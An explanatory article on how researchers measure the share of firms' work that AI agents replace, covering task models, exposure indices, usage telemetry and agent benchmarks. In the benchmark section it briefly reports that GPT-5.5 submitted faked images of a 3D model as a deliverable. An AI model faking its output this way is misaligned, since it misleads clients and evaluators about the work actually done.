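# Measuring how much work AI agents replace inside firms

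## What it means for an AI agent to replace work

AI agents are programs, built around language models, that do office work such as answering customers, reviewing documents or writing software. Measuring how much human work they replace is a young field that draws on labour economics and business accounting. Firms want the figure to plan their hiring, AI companies want to know how their products affect employment, and governments want numbers reliable enough to base laws on. Researchers score what AI could do, read logs of what people use it for, question workers and managers, run experiments, examine company accounts and estimate computing power. Their results differ widely, and much of the difference comes from what each study counts as replaced work.

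### Tasks and agents

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as answering a customer's request for help. A job is a bundle of tasks. Most jobs mix tasks that AI can do with tasks that it can't, so researchers usually analyse tasks first and then jobs. An occupation's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up by a stated amount. Exposure measures only what is possible, so a firm can employ people in a highly exposed occupation for years without giving any of their tasks to AI.

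An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a customer database, with little or no human direction between steps. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition. They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which emphasises a language model's control over its own steps and tools. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes single agents from "agentic AI", by which it means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over long periods.

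Measurement is difficult in borderline cases. A program that looks up an order, issues the refund and writes to the customer is an agent under any of these definitions, but one that suggests a reply for a person to edit and send probably isn't. A firm that starts to include such programs can greatly raise its reported figure without any change in how the work is done. Five coordinated agents that handle one refund also still complete only one task.

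People use AI in two broad ways. In automation, the AI completes a task it is given, and in augmentation, a person and the AI work on the task together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) classifies a step done by AI as augmented if a person verifies the output and automated if nobody does. In its example, a data scientist's work has five steps: defining the business question, fetching data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting it. She asks the AI for the report, and it fetches the data and runs the analysis as part of the same request. She checks only the draft, so fetching and analysis count as automated, drafting as augmented, and the other two steps as manual. AI is therefore used in three of the five steps but only one of her three tasks, because the paper counts the three AI steps, which share a single check at the end, as one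 task.

Whether AI automates a task or augments the person doing it doesn't determine whether it replaces work. Someone who drafts letters twice as fast with AI needs half the hours for the same letters, and the firm may end up with half as many letter-writers. An agent that produces a weekly report on its own has automated a task, but it hasn't replaced anyone's work if nobody would have written the report otherwise.

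### Why a count of AI output is not enough

Substitution is work that AI does and that people would have done if the AI had not been there. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same firm over the same period without the AI. A log can record that an agent closed 30,000 tickets, but not how many of them a person would otherwise have closed or how many would never have been sent.

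Counts of AI activity can therefore be very large without showing that AI replaced a similar amount of human work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports six hours of interactive agent work for every hour that employees worked, but the company probably would not have employed seven times as many people without the agents.

Some of what an agent produces replaces work people would have done anyway, and the rest is new work that nobody would have done without it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a survey of its own engineers and researchers in which 27% of the work they did with Claude was new in this sense, including nice-to-have dashboards and exploratory projects that would not have been worth the time by hand. The 27% is rough because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered answers in bands of twenty percentage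 points, and it rests on respondents' guesses about what would have been done without Claude. Someone would have done the other 73% anyway, but that figure does not measure displaced labour because it does not show how many hours Claude saved on that work.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, used language models to estimate how long engineers without AI would have needed to write the code that contributors added to a software repository. It treats this estimate as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built something else.

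Human-equivalent hours should be distinguished from displaced hours. Human-equivalent hours are the time people would have needed to produce what the agent produced. Displaced hours are the hours people would have worked without the agent minus the hours they actually worked, including time spent checking the AI. The two are equal only if people would have produced all of the agent's output without it and nobody has to check that output.

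### The economists' task model

Economists commonly model automation as machines taking over tasks, which may raise or lower employment. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a range of tasks that a firm divides between labour and capital, which here means machines and software. If the tasks are arranged in a row, capital does those up to a certain point and people do the rest. Automation moves that point so that capital takes over tasks people used to do, which is called the displacement effect.

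Its consequences follow from an identity:

wage bill = value added × labour's share of value added

Automation always lowers labour's share of value added. It also lowers costs, and a cheaper product sells more, which raises value added and the demand for people in the tasks they still do. Economists call this the productivity effect. If automation cuts labour's share from 60% to 54%, value added must grow by 11% to keep the wage bill steady. With less growth, the firm or industry pays its workers less in total even though it has become more productive.

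A technology can also counteract displacement by creating new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises both labour's share and the demand for labour. They applied the model to the United States and attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement (above all in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

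They inferred all this from data on whole industries. The same forces operate inside a single firm, but measuring them there requires looking much more closely at tasks, and the measurement can stop too early at several stages. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) distinguish four stages: exposure, adoption, the reassignment of a task and a change in employment. They model the reassignment stage, where moving a task from a person to an agent lowers the firm's costs exactly when the agent's cost, adjusted for the risk of errors and other failures, is below the person's. This determines who handles a given ticket, but they state that the model doesn't cover how the firm's scale responds, so it can't be used to predict how many tickets there will be once answering them becomes cheap.

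### One department, six answers

An imaginary support department has 100 people who together work 16,000 hours a month. An easy ticket takes a person 0.2 hours and a hard one 0.6. The department then introduces an agent. Each month, the agent closes 30,000 easy tickets, while people handle everything else and spend 1,200 hours checking the agent's work. The last row of the table gives the counterfactual, which a real firm would have to estimate.

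| | Easy tickets | Hard tickets | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 20,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 + 12,000 = 16,000 |
| With the agent | 38,000 (people close 8,000) | 22,000 | 1,600 + 13,200 + 1,200 checking = 16,000 |
| Same month without the agent | 22,000 | 22,000 | 4,400 + 13,200 = 17,600 |

Business would have grown by 10% even without the agent. The agent created the other 16,000 easy tickets, because customers who get a reply in seconds ask about things they would otherwise have looked up or let go. With a wage of $30 an hour and a price of $0.50 for each ticket the agent closes, there are at least six defensible ways to state the agent's share of the work.

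| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 30,000 ÷ 60,000 | 50% | How much of the traffic does the agent handle? |
| Human-equivalent hours | 6,000 ÷ 20,800 | 29% | How big is the agent's output, in staff time? |
| The same, net of checking | (6,000 − 1,200) ÷ 20,800 | 23% | How much less staff time does this output take than it would without the agent? |
| Displaced hours | (17,600 − 16,000) ÷ 17,600 | 9% | How much human work did the agent replace? |
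| Change in headcount | (100 − 100) ÷ 100 | 0% | Has the payroll shrunk since the agent came? |
| Cost | $15,000 ÷ $495,000 | 3% | What part of the bill goes to the agent? |

The agent's share falls from 50% of tickets to 29% of hours because it handled easy tickets. People would have needed 20,800 hours for all 60,000 tickets (7,600 for the easy ones and 13,200 for the hard ones), but only 6,000 of those hours for the 30,000 the agent handled.

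Of those 6,000 hours, 3,200 are the time people would have needed to answer the 16,000 additional tickets. These hours are new work, because nobody would have sent those tickets without the agent. Another 1,200 hours are offset by the time people spend checking. The remaining 1,600 hours are the net reduction in human work compared with what it would have been without the agent. In the terms of Acemoglu and Restrepo, the agent displaced 2,800 hours of answering easy tickets (4,400 in the counterfactual against 1,600 now), while checking is a new human task that reinstated 1,200. Lower costs raised demand, as their model predicts, but only for easy tickets, and the agent handled the increase. If the quick replies had also brought in 1,000 more hard tickets, people would have had 600 more hours of work, and the net reduction would have been only 1,000 hours.

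The 0% is also true, but it is the most likely of the six figures to mislead. At 160 hours each, 17,600 hours is the work of 110 people, so the department dismissed no one but also didn't hire ten people it would otherwise have needed. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a set of 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, likewise found few layoffs but reduced hiring. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent took over checking documents against its rules. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so the proportions may not hold at other firms, but it is clear enough that agents can replace work by reducing hiring without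 causing layoffs.

*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner. In it, 21% said their organisation had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. Counting the rest as zero, the average cut across all the organisations was about 3.5%. However, 45% reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving staff to other business units, neither of which counts as a cut.

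A firm's headcount can rise even while AI replaces many hours of work, provided it would have risen more without AI. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, matched spending data from the payments company Ramp with workforce records for more than 21,000 US firms and found that those investing heavily in AI grew their headcount by about 10% in the two years after adoption. The adopters were already growing faster than other firms, so it is hard to say how much of this growth AI caused.

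The 3% depends on prices. If the agent's price halved, its share of the bill would fall to about 1.5%, even though it closed just as many tickets. Cost still explains why the department uses the agent. An easy ticket costs $6 when a person answers it, and $1.70 when the agent does ($0.50 for the answer and $1.20 for checking). The agent therefore saves $4.30 per easy ticket, before the cost of its mistakes.

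### The choices behind a figure

Any figure for replaced work depends on five choices, and a reader who doesn't know them can't tell which of the six answers the figure resembles. One is the unit of work. Tickets are convenient because the department's software already counts them, but a count of closed tickets leaves out AI's help on tickets that staff close. If staff also used AI to draft replies to hard tickets, and this cut the time per ticket from 0.6 hours to 0.5, it would displace 2,200 hours, more than the agent does, even though the AI closed none of those tickets. A smaller unit would capture this help but would bring in the ambiguity of the data scientist's case, where AI did three-fifths of the afternoon's work measured by steps and one-third measured by tasks.

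Units then need weights. Weighting by time brought the agent's share down from 50% to 29%. If the specialists who take hard tickets earn twice as much as the people who take easy ones, weighting by wages lowers it further, to 18%. Time weights may still overstate the agent's share, because 0.2 hours is the average for all easy tickets and the ones an agent closes are likely to be the simplest.

Checking is harder to treat properly than a simple subtraction suggests. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each use AI to draft a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One reads the draft against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and is done in six. By the clock, the careless analyst has saved far more time, but the two wrong figures are still in the brief and someone will have to deal with them. Lijo's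 proposal is to report time saved together with the additional errors that get through, and to work out the break-even point:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ additional errors per task

In the support department, checking an agent's answer to a ticket takes 2.4 minutes and a person would take 12 minutes to write one, so the agent saves 9.6 minutes on every ticket that a person would otherwise have answered. If the agent sends out two more wrong answers per hundred than the staff would, it saves time on those tickets only if a wrong answer takes less than 480 minutes (9.6 ÷ 0.02), or eight hours, to put right. If a measurement leaves out errors, a firm can improve its result just by checking less. Cutting the checking from 1,200 hours to 300 would raise displaced hours from 9% to 14%, whether or not the agent had got any better.

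The result depends most on the counterfactual. If ticket numbers would have stayed where they were before the agent, the department would have needed 16,000 hours and the agent displaced nothing. If all 60,000 tickets would have come in anyway, the agent displaced 4,800 hours, or 23%. The 9% estimate lies between the two because it rests on the assumption that 16,000 customers wrote in only because the answer was quick. It also implicitly assumes that the firm would have hired ten more people rather than let the queue grow. If the firm would have refused to hire them, it would have worked 16,000 hours without the agent too, and the agent would have shortened the wait without replacing any hours.

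Firms' claims about what they would have done without AI need the same scrutiny. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), the Chinese business site Huxiu's account of the Anthropic interviews, mentions a startup that said it would need four times its staff without AI. It would more plausibly have made a smaller product, since a startup that can pay ten people usually can't pay forty. Its claim therefore doesn't show that AI does three-quarters of the work there.

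Finally, a measurement of replaced work depends on whether it includes people outside the firm. Huxiu reports that nine of the companies in the interviews cut back on outsourcing, including software development, legal work and customer service. If the imaginary department had been sending 10,000 easy tickets a month to a contractor and the agent took them over, it would replace 2,000 hours of work by the contractor's staff and none by the department's own. The result also depends on which departments are included. Huxiu describes heavy users of Claude who spend seconds sending seven-page AI-written instructions to their IT teams, who then spend far longer working out what the sender wants. A measurement that covers only the sender's department would count the minutes saved there but not the time lost in IT.

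## Scoring which tasks AI could take over

Exposure is the easiest quantity to estimate because it requires no data from firms. Researchers take a public list of the tasks in each occupation, judge whether AI could speed up each one, and add up the judgements. International bodies such as the OECD and the International Monetary Fund use the resulting indices to describe which workers AI may affect.

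### How an exposure index works

Most indices start from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes about 900 occupations through some 19,000 tasks. The index is a weighted sum of the ratings:

exposure of an occupation = sum of (weight of each task × rating of that task), with weights that add up to 1

Early indices took their ratings from indirect evidence. Felten and colleagues (2018) linked AI's capabilities to the human abilities that O*NET records for each occupation, and Webb (2020) matched the text of patents to descriptions of tasks. The usual reference is now the rubric that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote for language models. It has three classes:

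- E0, no exposure: a language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality of the result.
- E1, direct exposure: a language model alone, used through a chat window, could cut the time a person needs by at least half at the same quality.
- E2, exposure with software: the model alone could not halve the time, but additional software built on top of it could.

"The same quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They wanted one that raters could easily interpret, and they set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' estimates. A task that AI speeds up by a third therefore counts as unexposed, even if thousands of people do it all day.

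The three classes give three scores, which differ only in how much an E2 task counts. The scores below are for an occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, of which 6 are E1, 8 are E2 and 6 are E0.

| Score | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 | 6 ÷ 20 | 0.30 |
| Beta | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | (6 + 4) ÷ 20 | 0.50 |
| Zeta | E1 + E2 | (6 + 8) ÷ 20 | 0.70 |

Alpha is the lower bound and zeta is the upper bound. Most later studies use beta, where the half weight reflects the extra investment that the missing software would need.

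Weighting all tasks equally is rarely right. O*NET classifies some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks double weight. If 10 of the 20 tasks are core (2 E1, 3 E2 and 5 E0), beta falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Weighting tasks by working time can change beta more. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out that the same exposed tasks can take up very different shares of the day in two jobs, and they estimate those shares from O*NET's data on how often people do each task. If the six E0 tasks take up 60% of the working day, the E1 tasks 15% and the E2 tasks 25%, beta is about 0.28.

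Eloundou and colleagues collected ratings from people, mostly reviewers who had worked on OpenAI's models, and from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Both rated about 15% of tasks E1, and they agreed on whether a task was E1 in 81% of cases. That is not much higher than the 75% or so expected if each had picked 15% of the tasks at random. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave an E1 rating to only about a third of the tasks that people rated E1. Many of these disagreements cancel out when the ratings are averaged for each occupation, so the two sets of averages are much closer. A firm can therefore put some trust in the score for bookkeepers as a whole, but it shouldn't use the ratings to decide which of its bookkeepers' tasks to hand over to AI.

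### From occupations to a firm

A firm's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by the number of people in each:

exposure of a firm = sum of (share of staff in each occupation × exposure of that occupation)

A company with 100 support staff scored at 0.50, 40 programmers at 0.80 and 60 warehouse workers at 0.05 has an overall score of (50 + 32 + 3) ÷ 200, or about 0.43. If it outsources the warehouse work to a contractor, its score rises to 82 ÷ 140, or about 0.59, although nobody's work has changed. *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (2025), by Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, builds firm-level measures from the occupational scores. Any such measure relies on the assumption that people with the same job title do the same tasks everywhere, so two insurers with identical staff lists get identical scores even if one has automated its claims and the other still processes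 them on paper.

### How much to credit software that nobody has built

The half weight on E2 largely determines how many workers count as exposed. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, recalculated the 2023 scores with different weights and counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The count is 5.5 million with no weight on E2, 36.2 million with half weight, and 74.1 million with full weight, which is more than half of the workers in their data.

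Mouchel and colleagues also re-rated the tasks with seven openly available models and a rubric for a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in office software. Six of the seven gave more E1 ratings than GPT-4 had in 2023. The models put between 12% and 24% of tasks in the class where AI would halve the time only if someone built the right software or gave it access to images, against 41% in the original. In the version adjusted to match observed use of Claude, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Without that adjustment, the count of exposed workers was 39 million when the models received news and research passages, descriptions of the workplace and an instruction to look for the part of the task that takes the most time, and 69 million when they received none of these.

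Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle how much weight to give E2 tasks, because the weight represents how far unrealised potential should count as exposure today. That holds for a national index, but a single firm knows which software it has, so it can count an E2 task in full where the integration is running and as zero where it isn't.

Exposure scores also go out of date. The 2023 rubric described a model that could read at most 2,000 words and knew no recent facts. According to *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), the validity of such scores "decays rapidly" as the best models improve. Policy research still relies on them, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) finds that newer methods have mostly stayed within the research community.

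### Adding what people actually use

Anthropic's *observed exposure* is an attempt to narrow the gap between what AI could do and what it does. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combine the 2023 ratings with records of how people use Claude, which software sorts by O*NET task. As Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula, each task's score is a product of three terms:

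observed exposure of a task = U × F × A

- U is 1 if Claude's work-related traffic contains at least 100 observations of the task, and 0 otherwise.
- F is 1 if the task's beta rating is at least 0.5, which admits both E1 and E2 tasks, and 0 otherwise.
- A is the weight on automated use. It is 1 if people hand the whole task to Claude, 0.5 if they work on it together with Claude, and somewhere between for a mixture.

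The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Suppose that all 20 tasks in the occupation take equally long, and that 5 of the 14 feasible ones pass the usage threshold. If people fully automate 2 of those 5 and use Claude as an assistant in the other 3, observed exposure is (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 20, or about 0.18, compared with a beta of 0.50.

The gap is just as wide in real occupations. In computer and mathematical jobs, Massenkoff and McCrory put theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed score of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of US workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooks and lifeguards. Some of the gap has causes unrelated to the model's ability. For instance, authorising drug refills is an E1 task, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. They list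 legal constraints and human checks among the things that can limit use.

The 33% score counts assisted use at half weight, so the share of this work for which people use Claude could be anywhere from 33%, if all of that use is automated, to 66%, if none of it is. Part of the gap between 33% and 94% therefore comes from the weighting. The half weight also assumes that assisted use replaces less work than automated use, which may not be true in a given firm.

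The formula also makes the usage data less independent than they look. A task rated E0 scores zero no matter how often people use Claude for it, because F is zero. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) therefore warns against treating this kind of hybrid measure as independent evidence of adoption.

### Whose use the score reflects

A more damaging objection concerns the people behind the usage records. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, argue that once conversations enter the score, it measures two things at once: how well AI suits an occupation's tasks, and how many people in that occupation happen to use the platform. They compare each group's share of conversations with its share of employment:

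platform representation = share of conversations ÷ share of employment

Computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer product, a ratio of about 9. Among business customers who connect to Claude through their own software, the share is 52% and the ratio about 15. For food preparation, the consumer ratio is below 0.1. If lawyers do their AI-assisted research in a specialised legal product, their tasks may never reach 100 observations in Claude's traffic and would then look unexposed to AI.

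After reweighting to the actual workforce, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replace statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking. Reweighting also weakens a result that seemed to validate the measure. Massenkoff and McCrory had found that the US government projects slower job growth in occupations with higher observed exposure, a relationship that the 2023 ratings alone did not show. In Yin and Ogut's calculation, each additional standard deviation of exposure is associated with 0.70 percentage points less projected growth before reweighting and 0.38 after, a 45% reduction. When they used the scores to estimate AI's effect on employment, data from Claude's consumer and business channels gave results with opposite signs.

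The exact size of the correction is uncertain. Yin and Ogut assume that an occupation's score rises in proportion to its representation on the platform, but the formula has a threshold, so once a task has 100 observations, another 10,000 make no difference to U. Dividing by the ratio may therefore correct too much for programmers, whose tasks passed the threshold long ago. The basic criticism still holds, because a platform's reach determines which tasks pass the threshold.

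Even a perfectly representative score for an occupation would not show what happens in a particular firm. Using a national survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that exposure scores account for only part of the difference in how widely workers in various occupations, and on various tasks, have taken up AI. Within most tasks, fewer than half of the workers used generative AI, so adoption differs widely even among people doing nearly the same work. Usage scores can also be too low. Respondents to the survey in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) said that AI could do more of their work than their occupation's observed exposure suggests.

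### Why exposed work may stay with people

Exposure scores don't include prices, and cost is the plainest reason that people may keep doing a task AI could take over. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) applies the exposure method to robots and finds that they can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. The gap between what is possible and what is cost-competitive is surely smaller for language models, which are much cheaper to run than robots.

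The same average exposure to AI can have opposite effects on workers, depending on how it is spread over a job's tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, model workers who divide their time among tasks. If AI improves at all of an occupation's tasks, as a customer service chatbot might, workers have no other tasks to move their time to, and the firm needs fewer of them. If AI takes over one task completely, such as filing expense reports, workers spend the time on their other tasks and may become more valuable to the firm. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), who use the same model, give the example of automatic telephone switching, which covered the operator's whole job, and demand for operators collapsed.

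Hampole and colleagues used résumés to identify which firms employed people to build AI applications and what the applications did. They measured the AI exposure of each firm's other occupations by how closely the occupations' O*NET tasks matched the applications' descriptions. Firms that adopt AI tend to grow faster anyway, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers predicted each firm's adoption from the AI hiring of other firms from which it usually recruits. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure reduced its share of the firm's employment by about 14%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in how unevenly exposure was spread across its tasks raised that share by 8%.

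These are shares, so they don't translate directly into jobs. If an occupation makes up 100 of a firm's 1,000 employees, a 14% decline takes its share from 10% to 8.6%. If the firm also grows to 1,200 people, it will employ 103 in that occupation, slightly more than before. Hampole and colleagues found that AI made firms more productive, which offset much of the loss and left the overall effect on employment small. Their data on AI end in 2023, so they mostly describe the machine learning of the 2010s. An agent that can do nearly all of a job's tasks would leave less room for moving people to other work.

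Beta does not capture this difference. An occupation with 20 E2 tasks scores 0.50, the same as the one with 6 E1, 8 E2 and 6 E0 tasks. But once the software exists, AI would speed up all 20 tasks in the first occupation and only 14 in the second.

The order of the work also matters. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist who checks only the final draft of an AI-written report. They show that this single check can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that people do better. Suppose a job has three steps that each take a person ten minutes, and checking the AI's output takes five minutes no matter how many steps it has done. The AI is reliable on steps one and three but gets step two wrong 60% of the time.

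Scored separately, steps one and three pass the 50% test and step two fails it. Giving the AI step two alone would take an average of 11 minutes (5 of checking and 6 of redoing), compared with 10 by hand. A firm that followed the scores would spend 5 + 10 + 5 = 20 minutes on the job. It could instead let the AI do all three steps and check once. In 60% of cases, someone would then have to redo step two by hand (10 minutes), return step three to the AI and check again (5 minutes). The average would be 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 14 minutes, so the firm does best by giving the AI a step that the index lists as unexposed.

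By contrast, the saving shrinks when exposed steps are scattered among steps that AI does too badly to be worth including, even if the share of exposed steps is the same, because every return to a person adds a check. Demirer and colleagues looked for both effects in documented business processes and in O*NET occupations. O*NET doesn't record the sequence of tasks, so they ordered them with a language model. AI did steps in unbroken runs far more often than chance would produce. Similar steps were also more likely to go to AI where AI did the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with equal exposure, AI did a smaller share of the steps in those where the exposed steps were scattered.

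### Testing agents on paid work

Ratings are opinions about what AI could do. An alternative is to give agents real work and see whether the result is good enough. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues did this with freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the test consists of 240 projects from the platform Upwork in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered, which took a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

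The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The setup changed as well as the models. In the July round, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was up to $150 per project, three times the limit for the other models. An exposure index would show none of this progress until someone rated all the tasks again.

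A pass is stronger evidence than an E1 rating, because the agent delivered a whole project without help and people judged the actual files. Human judges matter because the AI judges the organisers tried overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model.

The 41.3% does not, however, measure the share of a firm's work that agents can replace. The projects are self-contained commissions with a written brief, while in most firms somebody has to work out what the brief should be. Design and media are prominent in the test but are a small part of what most companies do. The figure also counts projects rather than hours, and some projects took much longer than others, with an average of 28.9 hours, far above the median. However, 新智元 reports that the time a project took people was a poor guide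 to whether agents would fail it.

Failed attempts cost money too. The 240 projects were worth about $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. If an agent spends its full $150 budget on every attempt and passes 16.1% of the time, each accepted project costs about $930, more than the average freelancer's fee. At a 41.3% pass rate and the same budget, the cost falls to about $360. The firm also has to pay someone to check which deliverables are good. Human review was expensive in the test too, which is why the organisers tried AI judges.

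Epoch AI tested agents on work closer to what happens inside a firm. It gave them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the agents had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models scored an average of 65% on the grading criteria. This score includes partial credit, so it is not directly comparable with the 41.3% pass rate on freelance projects, and a report that meets two-thirds of its requirements may still be unusable. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the one that had passed 41.3% of the freelance projects, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

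## Reading AI providers' usage records

Tests on set projects measure what agents can do with work researchers give them, while AI providers' usage records show what customers actually ask AI to do. Providers have these records, also called telemetry, because requests to their models run on computers they control. The records cover millions of people, and Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure scores draw on them. One of the most detailed published series is the Anthropic Economic Index, whose data on Claude begin in January 2025.

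### How a conversation becomes a statistic

For *Economic primitives*, the Index report of January 2026, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat product, and one million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Both samples cover 13 to 20 November 2025. The chat sample includes only the Free, Pro and Max plans, so it misses work done on the Team and Enterprise plans that employers buy. The API sample includes only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it misses those that firms send through another company's cloud service.

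Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a procedure in which Claude reads each conversation and answers a list of questions about it, software adds up the answers, and researchers see only the totals. To stop anyone from recognising a user, the January report includes a combination of country and task only if it has at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts. For groups of similar requests, the minimum is 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

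One question asks which O*NET task the conversation belongs to. The most common answer is modifying software to correct errors, with 6% of chat conversations and about 10% of API records. Another asks how the user and Claude worked together, and offers five labels:

| Label | What the user does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task and takes the result with little back-and-forth | Automation |
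| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and sends back corrections | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for comments on their own work | Augmentation |

If the support worker takes Claude's first draft, her conversation is classed as directive, which counts as automation. The label describes only the conversation, so it stays the same even if she then spends ten minutes correcting the draft in her email program. Demirer and colleagues would count the same reply as augmented, because a person checked it.

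The January report added five "economic primitives", sets of questions that Claude answers about each conversation. They cover the complexity of the task, the skills of the user and of Claude, the purpose (work, coursework or personal), how much Claude decides on its own (autonomy), and whether it succeeded. Autonomy is separate from automation, since a request to translate a paragraph is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide.

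| November 2025 | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 46% | 74% |
| Directive | 32% | 64% |
| Time a person would need alone (average) | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Time a person needs with Claude (average) | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Successful | 67% | 49% |

Anthropic checked these answers against a researcher's ratings of a small set of chats that users had submitted as feedback, and describes the answers as accurate in direction but not exact. The API figures need extra care because each record contains a single request and its response, with no link to earlier requests. Claude may therefore be judging only part of a task, which could explain some of the low success rate.

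The definition of success matters at least as much. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. In sessions where people in software jobs changed code, 89% were at least partly successful, but only 34% were fully successful and left hard evidence, such as passing tests. A firm that multiplied its agent's output by the first rate would credit the agent with 2.6 times as much work as one that used the second.

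### How much of the use is automated

In November 2025, augmentation made up 52% of Claude.ai conversations and automation 45%, with the rest in neither group. On the API, automation made up about three-quarters. The chat figures have moved in both directions since the series began. (The August totals below follow from the changes that Anthropic reported in January.)

| Claude.ai data from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive alone |
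|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

These are still the latest exact shares in the main text of an Index report. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March report, found slightly more augmentation on Claude.ai and a sharp fall in automation on the API in data from February 2026, but gave no percentages for either. The June report has no overall split. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's online dashboard for the Index still listed its last update as 26 June.

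The fall on the API could have happened without firms automating less. Claude Code had come to make up a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it breaks a coding job into many small requests, each of which Anthropic labels as a separate task. Suppose that in a month a firm uses Claude to process 100 refunds, at three requests each, and to fix 10 bugs, at 70 requests each. Coding makes up 70% of its 1,000 records but 9% of its jobs. If Claude fixes 20 bugs and processes another 100 refunds the next month, the refunds' share of the records drops from 30% to 18%.

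Labels can also shift when the model that assigns them changes. Between the August and November samples, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier. It had found earlier that such changes usually have modest effects, but even a modest effect could account for part of the fall in automation over those three months, which was only four percentage points. A sample of a million conversations reduces random sampling error to about 0.1 points, but it doesn't reduce labelling errors. If a classifier labels 15% of augmented conversations as automated and 5% of automated ones as augmented, it will report a true automation share of 45% as 51%. Anthropic could measure the effect of changing classifiers by having the old and new models label the same conversations.

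The June report changed the method more. Anthropic now samples continuously instead of for one week, and combines chat with Cowork, another of its products, in most of the results. It also linked usage records to a survey of users and added a classifier for what each conversation produces. Among work conversations, 20% produce a document or report, 9% an explanation and 7% an email draft. The classifier is an improvement for measuring work because a finished report is much closer to a unit of work than a conversation is.

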